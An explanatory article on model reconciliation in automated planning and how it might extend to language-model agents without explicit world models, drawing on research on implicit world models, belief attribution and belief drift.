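# Model reconciliation with language-model agents that have no explicit world model

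## Model reconciliation in planning and what it assumes

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining a plan to someone who understands the task differently. It comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the planner) works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A good plan can look wasteful or wrong to a person who lacks some fact about the task, such as that a door on the short route is locked. Explaining the planner's reasoning step by step does little to help, because the reasoning starts from the missing fact. A system that uses model reconciliation finds the missing facts and tells the person just enough of them to see that the plan is the best one available.

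*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Earlier systems had mostly justified a plan in terms of the planner's own model of the task, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". The new method compares the planner's model with the user's, so it needs the planner's model to be written down. A classical planner cannot plan without such a model, but a language-model agent acts by generating text and commands and has no written model. It is not obvious what should replace it.

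### What a planning model contains

A planning model describes a task precisely enough for a program to search for a solution. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book from the same research group, define it as

$$M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$$

Here $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact not in the set counts as false. $I$ is the initial state, and $G$ is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end. $A$ is the set of actions, and $C$ gives each action a positive cost.

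An action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must all be true before anyone can carry it out. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, $\text{adds}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{dels}(a)$. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a)$$

and if they don't hold, the action fails. A plan $\pi$ is a sequence of actions. Its cost in a model, $C(\pi, M)$, is the sum of the costs of its actions if the sequence runs and reaches the goal, and infinity otherwise. The cost of the cheapest plan is $C^*_M$, and a plan with exactly that cost is optimal.

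Whether a plan works, and whether it is optimal, depends on the model. The same four actions can be optimal in one model, valid but suboptimal in a second and impossible in a third. A sensible plan can therefore puzzle a sensible person whose model differs from the one used to make it.

### The model reconciliation problem

Two models matter for an explanation. The agent's model, $M^R$, is the agent's account of the current state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The user's model, $M^R_h$, is what the user takes the agent's model to be. (The 2017 paper writes $M^H$ for it. The book keeps $M^H$ for the user's model of their own abilities, which is a different thing: a person can know perfectly well how they would carry a box across a room and still be wrong about how a robot has to do it.)

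A model reconciliation problem consists of both models and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in the agent's:

$$\langle \pi^*, \langle M^R, M^R_h \rangle \rangle \quad \text{where} \quad C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$$

An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of changes to the user's model after which the plan is optimal there too:

$$\widehat{M}^R_h = M^R_h + \mathcal{E} \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{M}^R_h}$$

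To find such a set, the method first breaks each model $M$ into a set $\Gamma(M)$ of single statements, such as "*move* has the precondition *hand tucked*" or "the initial state includes *block at location 1*". Each permitted change either adds one statement from $\Gamma(M^R)$ to the user's model or removes one that $\Gamma(M^R)$ does not contain. An explanation can therefore leave things out, but it can't include anything that is false according to the agent's model.

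The paper's running example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. In the agent's model, the action *move* therefore has the preconditions *hand tucked* and *crouched*, in addition to being in the right place. The action *tuck* achieves both, because the torso lowers so that the arm can rest on the base. A separate action, *crouch*, only lowers the torso.

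In the user's model, *move* has neither precondition, and *tuck* tucks the arm without lowering the torso. Suppose the robot has to carry a block from one location to another, and each action has a cost of 1. The user expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down, at a cost of 3. The robot also tucks after picking up the block and before moving, which brings the cost to 4. In the user's model, this plan would work, but the tuck is unnecessary.

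The user's model needs only one correction, which is to add *hand tucked* as a precondition of *move*. The three-action plan then fails at *move*, no plan with fewer than four actions reaches the goal, and the robot's plan is optimal.

The user still does not know that the robot must crouch. If the robot were given a different task, one that starts with its arm tucked and its torso raised, the user would expect it to drive straight off, but the robot would lower its torso first. The explanation is still valid, because reconciliation requires only that the two models agree that one particular plan is the best, and they can do that while disagreeing about much else. Chakraborti and colleagues regard this as a useful property and compare it with the way doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors.

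### Kinds of explanation

Fetch's model and the user's differ in three statements, so there are only eight combinations of corrections the user could have received. It is possible to work out all of them by hand:

| Corrections in the user's model | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | No |
| *Move* needs *hand tucked* | 4 | 4 | Yes |
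| *Move* needs *crouched* | Infinite (fails) | 4 | No |
| *Tuck* also lowers the torso | 4 | 3 | No |
| *Move* needs *hand tucked* and *crouched* | Infinite (fails) | 5 | No |
| *Move* needs *hand tucked*; *tuck* also lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| *Move* needs *crouched*; *tuck* also lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

An explanation is **complete** if the plan is optimal in the updated user's model, so every row with a "yes" is a complete explanation. (The 2017 paper also allows weaker explanations, which only narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the optimal cost.) Listing every difference between the models, as in the last row, is always complete, but the list can be very long for realistic models. The paper also considers listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan. This is easy but can fail, because the user may be mistaken about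 an action the plan doesn't use. For example, a user who wrongly believes in a free shortcut will still prefer it, however well they understand the robot's route.

A **minimally complete** explanation is the shortest complete one:

$$\mathcal{E}^{MCE} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} \left| \Gamma(\widehat{M}^R_h) \,\Delta\, \Gamma(M^R_h) \right| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{M}^R_h}$$

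where $\Delta$ picks out the statements that are in one model and not in the other. For Fetch it is the single correction about the tucked hand. People seem to arrive at this kind of explanation without any algorithm. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a study in which participants had to explain a route to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs, and when the instructions were to give as little information as possible, most of the explanations were minimally complete.

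A later correction can invalidate a short explanation, even if the correction is true. Suppose the user has accepted the correction about the tucked hand and then learns that *move* also requires crouching (fifth row of the table). The user still believes that tucking leaves the torso up, so they now expect a five-action plan in which the robot tucks and then crouches, and they think the robot's actual plan must fail. An explanation is **monotonic** if the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user goes on to learn. In the paper's example for Fetch, a shortest monotonic explanation tells the user that *move* requires crouching and that *tuck* lowers the torso. The table gives another of the same length, which pairs the effect of *tuck* with the tucked-hand precondition. The paper includes a proof that such explanations need not be unique.

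A complete explanation has to show that the agent's plan is at least as good as every plan the user could come up with. If the user says which plan they expected, the explanation only has to make that one comparison, which may take fewer corrections.

### What the method takes for granted

The definitions rest on several assumptions, and Chakraborti and colleagues are open about most of them.

The agent has an explicit model, and the method treats that model as the ground truth. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's correctness first among the method's implicit assumptions and calls it reasonable, since the explanation comes from the agent's side. Corrections therefore go only from the agent to the user. If Fetch could drive safely with its arm out, the method would still produce the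 correction about the tucked hand, and a user who accepted it would share the robot's mistake. The 2017 paper mentions that a user might instead negotiate and get the robot's model changed, but it does not develop the idea.

The agent and the user also need a shared vocabulary. The explanation "*Move* has the precondition *hand tucked*" is useful only to someone who knows what the two terms refer to. Sreedharan and colleagues call a shared vocabulary a prerequisite for this kind of explanation and devote a separate chapter to agents whose models users cannot read.

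The plan has to be optimal in the agent's model, because this guarantees that a complete explanation exists. In the worst case, the agent explains every difference between the two models, which makes the user's model identical to its own, and the plan is optimal there by assumption. The guarantee fails if the plan is suboptimal, since a user who learns everything in the agent's model will correctly conclude that there was a better plan. Users may also have questions unrelated to the best plan. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) criticises the usual focus on optimality for this reason, and extends explanations to cases where the robot and user disagree about the initial state of the world.

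The method also requires the user's model, in the same form as the agent's. The 2017 paper acknowledges that in practice an agent would have to learn this model, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is available in PDDL, the standard language for writing planning models. The assistive-robotics paper calls this unrealistic because nobody wants to spell out their entire mental model for a machine. Other researchers have avoided this requirement. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), for example, describes how to predict the way a piece of information will change a user's expectations without writing down the user's model.

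Finally, model reconciliation assumes that the user can reason as well as the planner. Completeness means that no better plan exists in the updated model, but this helps only if the user can see it, and most people can't when the plan is long and has many alternatives. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) use the term inference reconciliation for the separate problem of helping a user who has the right facts but can't work out what follows from them. According to the book, a systematic treatment would need an accurate model of human reasoning, which the field is far from having.

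Vasileiou and colleagues add that both models are usually deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same effect. Their own work relaxes this assumption by attaching probabilities to the user's model. Changing the assumptions about the user's model is fairly typical of the research since 2017. According to the 2020 survey, most of the follow-up work has either done this or widened the range of problems. Most of the research still assumes that the agent's model is a file that somebody can open.

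### Success as a calculation

If all the assumptions hold, a program can check an explanation by applying the corrections to the user's model, running a planner on the result, and comparing the cost of the agent's plan with that of the cheapest plan. For Fetch, both cost 4, so the explanation succeeds. The check doesn't require questioning or observing the user, because the definition of success mentions only the two written models and the plan.

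The obvious way to find the shortest explanation can be slow. It starts from the user's model and tries one correction, then two, and so on, running a planner at every step. Chakraborti and colleagues tested a search of this kind on standard planning problems, using faulty user models they made by deleting preconditions and effects at random. In BlocksWorld, a toy domain about stacking blocks, two or three corrections were enough even when the models differed in ten places. But on one BlocksWorld problem, the search time rose from about 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten. They therefore propose a faster approximation that skips the full test of optimality. It checks that the plan works, that the plan's cost has fallen or the user's expected plan has failed, and that every action in the plan contributes something. The resulting explanation may be incomplete.

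Some of the slowness is inherent. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, published in 2022, turns the search for a minimal explanation into a yes-or-no question and proves it $\Sigma^P_2$-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The difficulty is only in computing time, since it is clear what the right answer would be and how to recognise it.

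### Agents without a written model

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which normally stay fixed while people use it.

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, to complete a user's task. An ordinary program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The program then runs any command in the model's output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task is finished or something stops it.

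Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model, which is everything the model receives as input when it produces its next output. For an agent, this typically includes the instructions, the request, its own earlier output and the results of the commands it has run. An instance is one set of weights together with one context. The same weights can serve thousands of tasks at once, so one instance may have just read a configuration file that another has not read, and the two may then act differently on the same request.

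Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to free some disk space on a server. The agent inspects the server and proposes stopping the database, deleting the old log files, and restarting the database. The user expected it only to delete the files and is unhappy about taking the database down. A request like this already reflects the user's picture of the task. *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents notice when a user's beliefs differ from reality, treats an instruction as a product of the user's current mental model, not as a direct description of the environment.

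If the agent were a classical planner, this case would work like the Fetch example. In both models, the goal is to have free space and a running database. In the user's model, deleting the logs has no special preconditions, so the optimal plan is that single action. The agent's model has one additional line, which gives *delete old logs* the precondition *database stopped*, so its optimal plan has three actions. The explanation consists of that line. Once it is added to the user's model, deletion alone fails, the three-step plan is optimal, and the user can see why the agent stops the database. The user can also find the line in the agent's model. If someone removes it and runs the planner again, the new plan will no longer stop the database.

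The language-model agent may propose the same three commands, but it has no such file. Its weights contain no entry for *delete old logs* that lists its preconditions, and its context may mention the database or the log files without indicating whether the database must be stopped before the logs can be deleted. The agent may propose stopping the database because some command output showed that it was holding the files open, because the agent's instructions include a general rule about stopping services before maintenance, or because the model learned from many administrators' guides in which people habitually stop the service first. Each of these reasons would call for a different explanation, but the user would see the same commands in all three cases.

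*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language-model agents, contrasts agents that have explicit, maintainable world models with agents whose models are implicit and fragmented. It predicts that agents with explicit models will do better on its criteria even when both kinds complete their tasks equally often. Implicit models pose a more basic problem for reconciliation, which needs $M^R$ before it can compute any corrections. In the server example, the only relevant part of $M^R$ is one precondition. Anyone can point to that precondition in a planner, but it is unclear where to find it in a language-model agent.

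## Whether a language-model agent has one implicit model

People rarely write down their models either. An administrator who always stops a database before deleting its logs has probably never listed the preconditions of *delete old logs*, but her colleagues can infer her beliefs from her actions. A language-model agent might likewise have an implicit model, which nobody has written down but which others attribute to the agent from its behaviour or internal states. If so, a system could recover the relevant part and use it as $M^R$.

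Suppose the server agent has just proposed stopping the database before deleting the logs. The user opens a new conversation with the same language model, asks whether it is safe to delete old database logs while the database is running, and gets the answer yes. The user then returns to the original conversation and asks for a script that repeats the clean-up every night, and the agent writes one that deletes the logs without stopping the database.

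The agent may have no model of the server, only a tendency to produce commands that administrators often use. It may have a model whose parts contradict each other, which would explain why the plan and the script disagree within one conversation. Or it may have had a sound model when it made the plan, because it had just read that the database was holding the files open, but the new conversation did not include that information. These possibilities raise separate questions about whether an implicit model exists, whether it is coherent, and whether it stays the same across contexts.

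### A proof that capable agents contain a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds reliably at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. An outsider can recover that model from the agent's choices alone. The result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world internally.

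They use "world model" to mean an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A planning model expresses this information in the preconditions and effects of its actions. The estimate doesn't include costs or the goal, which the agent receives from outside, so even recovering it perfectly would supply only part of $M^R$.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, is given a goal, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals ("reach this state, then take this action") or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

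The agent also has to be competent. For every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The failure rate $\delta$ is 0 for a perfect agent, and a value of 1 guarantees nothing. If all these conditions hold and $n$ is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

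$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$.

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable and as it masters deeper goals. For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$. A much less reliable agent, with $\delta = 0.9$, has the same bound if $n = 901$.

The recovery procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent has to pull it 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A good agent aims for more than $r$ when $r$ is small and switches to at most $r$ once $r$ reaches roughly the median number of openings. If an optimal agent switches at $r = 30$, the probability is about 0.3. A less reliable agent switches less precisely,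 which leaves a range of possible values. An observer can reconstruct the whole environment by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, without seeing what any action does.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

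The goals must have several steps. A second proof shows that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next action, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

### How far the proof applies to language-model agents

Most of these assumptions fail on a server. The agent sees only the output of the commands it has run, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. After the agent deletes a file that has no backup, it can no longer reach some states. Other users and scheduled jobs change the server while the agent works, and language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. An engineer could remove some of these obstacles by running the agent on a virtual machine, restoring a snapshot after every attempt, and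 always taking the most probable token, but the agent would still have only a partial view.

Competence is harder to judge, because an agent may be very good at the maintenance tasks people set without being good at goals such as "delete a log file a hundred times and crash the database at most thirty times". The proof needs competence at only $n$ goals, but they are goals of this artificial kind. The experiments suggest that the procedure tolerates a good deal of failure, though they used a world with 20 states, far fewer than a server has. The theorem makes it hard to believe that an agent could succeed at long and varied tasks without a world model, but it doesn't prove that language-model agents have one.

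Even if an agent met every condition, the recovered model might lack the fact that an explanation needs, because the error bound is loose for rare outcomes. If deleting an open log file crashes the database one time in a hundred, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ and $n = 101$ could be wrong about that probability by about 0.02, which is twice its actual value. An agent that treated the crash as impossible would therefore be within the bound, even though the risk of a crash may be the whole reason for stopping the database.

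The procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities, but $M^R$ should include any mistakes the agent makes about the task. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would recover the agent's own view by assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, rather than in the true environment. This is closer to what reconciliation needs, but it presupposes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently. They also note that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

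### Good predictions from incoherent models

An implicit model is coherent if the same set of statements accounts for what the agent does across different tasks. Testing this requires a domain where researchers already know the true model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the streets of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in directions from taxi rides. The networks never saw the true model, which is a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

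The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two points. But a high rate of legal moves proves little, as a variant of Connect 4 shows. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

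Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, and routes that end at different intersections should allow different ones. The networks did badly on these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the predicted turns. It looked little like Manhattan and contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

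In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network carries one model from task to task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's laws in order to predict the orbits, it should have needed only a little data to get the forces right. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation. The formula also differed between subsets of the data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics that were good enough to predict orbits.

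A similar result appeared with the board game Othello. When a network trained on Othello games had to learn a new task from a few examples, it tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even if the pieces were in different places. During training, it had only needed to predict legal moves.

This gives sceptics a good argument. People credit an agent with a model because it performs well, but where researchers could check, near-perfect performance coexisted with an incoherent model that the usual tests missed. Nobody has a complete true model of a working server to check against, so a long record of correct commands is weak evidence of one coherent model. If the agent works from heuristics, a neat explanation such as "deleting logs requires a stopped database" may fit this plan and nothing else the agent does. The user would accept it and wrongly expect the agent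 to follow it next time.

The results of both studies may not carry over to general language models. Each network learned from one kind of sequence, such as turns or orbits. A general language model has also learned from street maps, physics textbooks and database manuals, which give the rules explicitly. This broader training doesn't show that its implicit models are coherent.

The taxi study is also compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A network that fails when there is a detour isn't competent across a wide range of goals, so the theorem doesn't require it to have an accurate map. Together, the results suggest that a coherent model is necessary for broad competence but not for narrow competence. If so, the disagreement about language-model agents is largely about how broad their competence is, which may well differ between databases and obscure in-house software.

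*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a subtler kind of incoherence in language models with up to 397 billion parameters. The researchers gave models a belief about how often something happens by showing them a series of outcomes, giving them a summary, or telling them the rate, among other methods. Models that had given the same answer could then respond very differently to the same new evidence. Changing the question was enough to produce this effect, even when an ideal reasoner would have given both versions the same answer. With one wording, no amount of evidence moved a rate that the model had been told, and with another, the rate counted for as much as 54 observations.

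Two server agents might likewise agree that the database must be stopped, one because it read a command's output and the other because of a rule in its instructions. A written planning model would contain the same precondition for both agents. But if a new command showed that the log files were closed, one agent might drop the precondition and the other might keep it.

### Two standards for attributing a belief

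Experiments alone can't settle whether an agent believes that the database must be stopped, because people disagree about what a belief is. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), much of the debate over whether language models have human-like capacities or only match patterns comes from philosophical disagreements like this one.

Interpretationists hold that an agent has a belief if attributing the belief makes good sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates the view with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett counts a system as a believer "in the fullest sense" if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it acts rationally on what it believes and wants. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models. On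 this view, a model has a belief if its behaviour shows the right patterns, even if no particular part of the network corresponds to that belief.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a user who mentions a personal detail that the language model brings up again later in the conversation. An interpretationist can say at once that something in the system formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state that has this content and helps produce the later output. There are several proposals for what such a state must be like, including Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* restates. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy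 key conditions from each of the main theories of representation.

An interpretationist would test whether the server agent still stops the database when the situation changes, such as when the logs belong to another program or a command shows that no process has the files open. If attributing the precondition to the agent predicts what it does in all these cases, the interpretationist would conclude that it has the belief. A representationalist would ask whether a state representing the precondition was active when the agent wrote its plan, and whether the plan would have changed without that state.

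Interpretationism suits reconciliation, which aims to get the user to expect what the agent does. But the same behaviour can fit more than one model. "Deleting logs requires a stopped database" and "any maintenance requires stopped services" both predict the agent's three commands, yet they yield different predictions for next week. Richens and colleagues note that beliefs and desires can be fitted even to an agent that acts at random. Interpretationists therefore add constraints. In 2025 work summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman require the attributed beliefs and desires to be coherent, fairly simple and successful at predicting behaviour. A random agent fails this test, and so, arguably, does a taxi network whose turns can be explained only by adding imaginary flyovers to the map.

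Representationalism fits better with users' usual idea of an explanation. Someone who hears that the agent stopped the database *because* the logs were open will assume the open logs affected the plan. A belief attributed to the agent that merely predicts the same commands doesn't establish this.

### Weights, instances and personas

Whichever standard applies, something has to hold the belief. The weights are an obvious candidate, since they are what people usually mean when they name a language model. Training can put beliefs there. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on immediate reactions that stemmed from one core belief. The training changed much more than the reactions, and in two of the three areas of belief studied, the instilled belief predicted the model's behaviour on other measures.

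But the weights alone don't determine what an agent takes to be true on a particular server. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a language model as starting without any specific set of beliefs. The context narrows down the beliefs of a hypothetical author, and the model continues the text as that author would. As Beckmann and Butlin report, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that users don't talk to the weights, partly because the same weights behave very differently in different contexts and don't change during a conversation. Goldstein and Lederman agree that attributing beliefs to the weights doesn't predict behaviour well enough.

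Hardware is no better as the unit that has the model, since a service may process one conversation on several machines and many conversations on one machine. The remaining candidate is the instance. An instance that has read the list of open files can hold a belief about them that another with the same weights lacks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that instances with the same weights tended to have similar beliefs, but that evidence from the same instance generally gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin.

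Identifying the same instance over time is also difficult, because an agent's context grows with every command and some services switch to a different language model partway through a conversation. In his talk abstract, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that users interact with a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, leaving open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. In his view, the entity can survive a switch of models because the new model takes over the conversation.

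Beckmann and Butlin disagree, based on how language models work. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens. These results can include plans. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude wrote the line's first word. If a different model took over in the middle of the line, it would receive only the words so far and might finish with another rhyme.

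An agent may hand its work from one language model to another. If the first model stops the database, the second can read in the transcript that it is down. But if the first never wrote out its reason, the second has to infer one, which may be different. An explanation of the whole plan could then need two versions of $M^R$.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, which they define as stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. One example is the helpful assistant that companies train their models to present. Long conversations can draw a model into other personas, such as one that claims to be conscious. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and shifted the model's stored intermediate results toward the assistant persona without changing the text. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the change and ten times without it.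 The model always called itself a language model with the change and a "ghost in the machine" without it. They describe the results as preliminary.

A change of persona matters for reconciliation if it also changes what the agent takes to be true about its task. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that the internal direction marking a claim as true or false depends on the persona. They also cite evidence that ordinary role-play, such as answering as a historical figure, leaves these representations mostly intact. So an agent that adopts the tone of a cheerful support engineer probably still believes the same things about the log files. A deeper change of persona might alter those beliefs, but none of this evidence concerns factual beliefs about a server.

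They conclude that the instance is a serious candidate for the holder of mental states, as are a persona confined to a single conversation and a persona that recurs across conversations. An explanation of a plan can use whichever candidate best accounts for the plan, without settling which is right as a theory of mind. For most agents, this will be the instance that produced the plan.

### Beliefs that drift as the context grows

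An instance's beliefs can change while it works, and they should if it learns something relevant, but they can also change for worse reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long activity. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position, and checked whether the choice changed.

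In some activities, another model argued with the tested model for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer risky requests. In others, the tested model read long documents or did its own research on political topics. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of two tested models changed position.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
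|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion by giving information | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The models' stated beliefs and behaviour often changed together, but not by the same amount. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its answers more often than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. In the persuasion experiments, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A user who checked only the model's stated beliefs would have missed part of the change.

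Geng and colleagues tested models from 2025 on moral and political questions on which reasonable people disagree. They also chose safety requests on which the models had initially given different answers, which left plenty of room for persuasion. An agent's belief about whether a process has a file open may be much more stable, because the question has a definite answer that the agent can check by running a command. Still, the study shows that an instance's answer at the start of a long session does not reliably predict its answer or actions at the end.

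### One believer with several sets of beliefs

Drift can't explain the nightly script in the server example if the agent wrote it immediately after the plan. The same instance of the agent seems to hold both that the database must be stopped and that it needn't be. Philosophers have described people in much the same position, so the conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has no belief on the matter.

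In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and that he relied on different fragments in different situations, never on all of them at once.

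Andy Egan later argued that fragmentation can be useful to a believer whose sources of information are imperfect, since a mistake in one fragment doesn't spread to everything else. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea by using a table to describe which information is available to a believer for which purpose. For example, a person may instantly recognise "dreamt" as an English word but fail to think of a word that ends in "mt", so they have the information for the first task but not for the second.

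The server agent could be fragmented in this way. When it works through a maintenance plan step by step, it has the precondition available. When it writes a script, it follows the pattern of the many clean-up scripts in its training data, most of which only delete files. A user could then rely on the precondition to predict the agent's maintenance plans, but not its scripts.

Fragmentation is less damaging to reconciliation than having no model. The method needs the plan to be optimal in a model that the agent was using, and a single fragment can be that model even if it conflicts with others. But the fragment has to be stable enough to support predictions about similar tasks. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues applies a different law to each slice of the data, so it hardly counts as fragmented. Lewis gave up his combination of beliefs once he noticed the conflict, but the server agent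 might not. When told that its script contradicts its plan, it may revise either one, or it may apologise and do the same thing in its next script.

### Specifying the agent's model

A classical planner has one $M^R$, and naming the planner is enough to identify it. For a language-model agent, the symbol needs at least three arguments:

$$M^R(w, c, q)$$

where $w$ is the set of weights, $c$ is the context and $q$ is the task for which the agent is using its beliefs. Leaving out $c$ combines the agent that read the list of open files with one that never saw it. Leaving out $q$ combines the plan with the script. A persona doesn't need its own argument in ordinary use, because the weights and the context determine which one is active, but it would if someone altered the model's internal states directly, as Beckmann and Butlin did. Since agents usually choose tokens partly at random, the same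 three arguments may also yield different plans on different runs, and a precondition that shows up in half of them is not a firm belief.

Anyone who attributes a model to the agent should also state the standard they are using. "The agent's model includes the precondition *database stopped*" may mean that a model with this precondition predicts what the agent does, or that an internal state with this content helped produce the plan. The two claims need different evidence, and the second can be false even when the first is true.

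Reconciliation seldom needs the agent's whole model. In the server example, it only needs to establish what one instance of the agent assumed about one precondition when it proposed the plan. Most worries about global coherence then don't apply, since the agent's views on street maps or planetary orbits are irrelevant. But that assumption is hard to recover later, because each new question from the user becomes part of the context. When the user asks why the database has to stop, the answer comes from an instance that has read a question the planning instance had not.

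## The agent's stated assumptions as its model

One way around this problem is to have the agent write down its reasons before anyone asks for them. A stated assumption is a claim about the task that the agent writes down as it works. A list of these claims is the simplest stand-in for $M^R$, the agent's explicit model, during reconciliation.

The procedure needs no special software. The user tells the agent to list its assumptions about the task before it proposes a plan. The user then checks the list for anything that differs from their own understanding of the task and discusses those points with the agent. Suppose the server agent writes "the database holds the logs open" above its three commands. The user had assumed that nothing was using the old logs, so they have found a difference between the two models. If they accept the claim, their model changes, as it would in ordinary reconciliation.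 If they know that the database closed those files last night, they can object, and the agent may change its plan.

Because the user does the comparing, nobody has to write out $M^R_h$, which is one of the least realistic requirements of the original method. But without it, no program can pick out the few claims that matter to this particular user, so the user has to read the whole list.

### The case for written assumptions

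The agent lists its assumptions in the user's own language, so anyone who can write the request can probably read the list. The instance that makes the plan also writes the list while working on the task, so the list is specific to the weights, context and purpose behind that plan.

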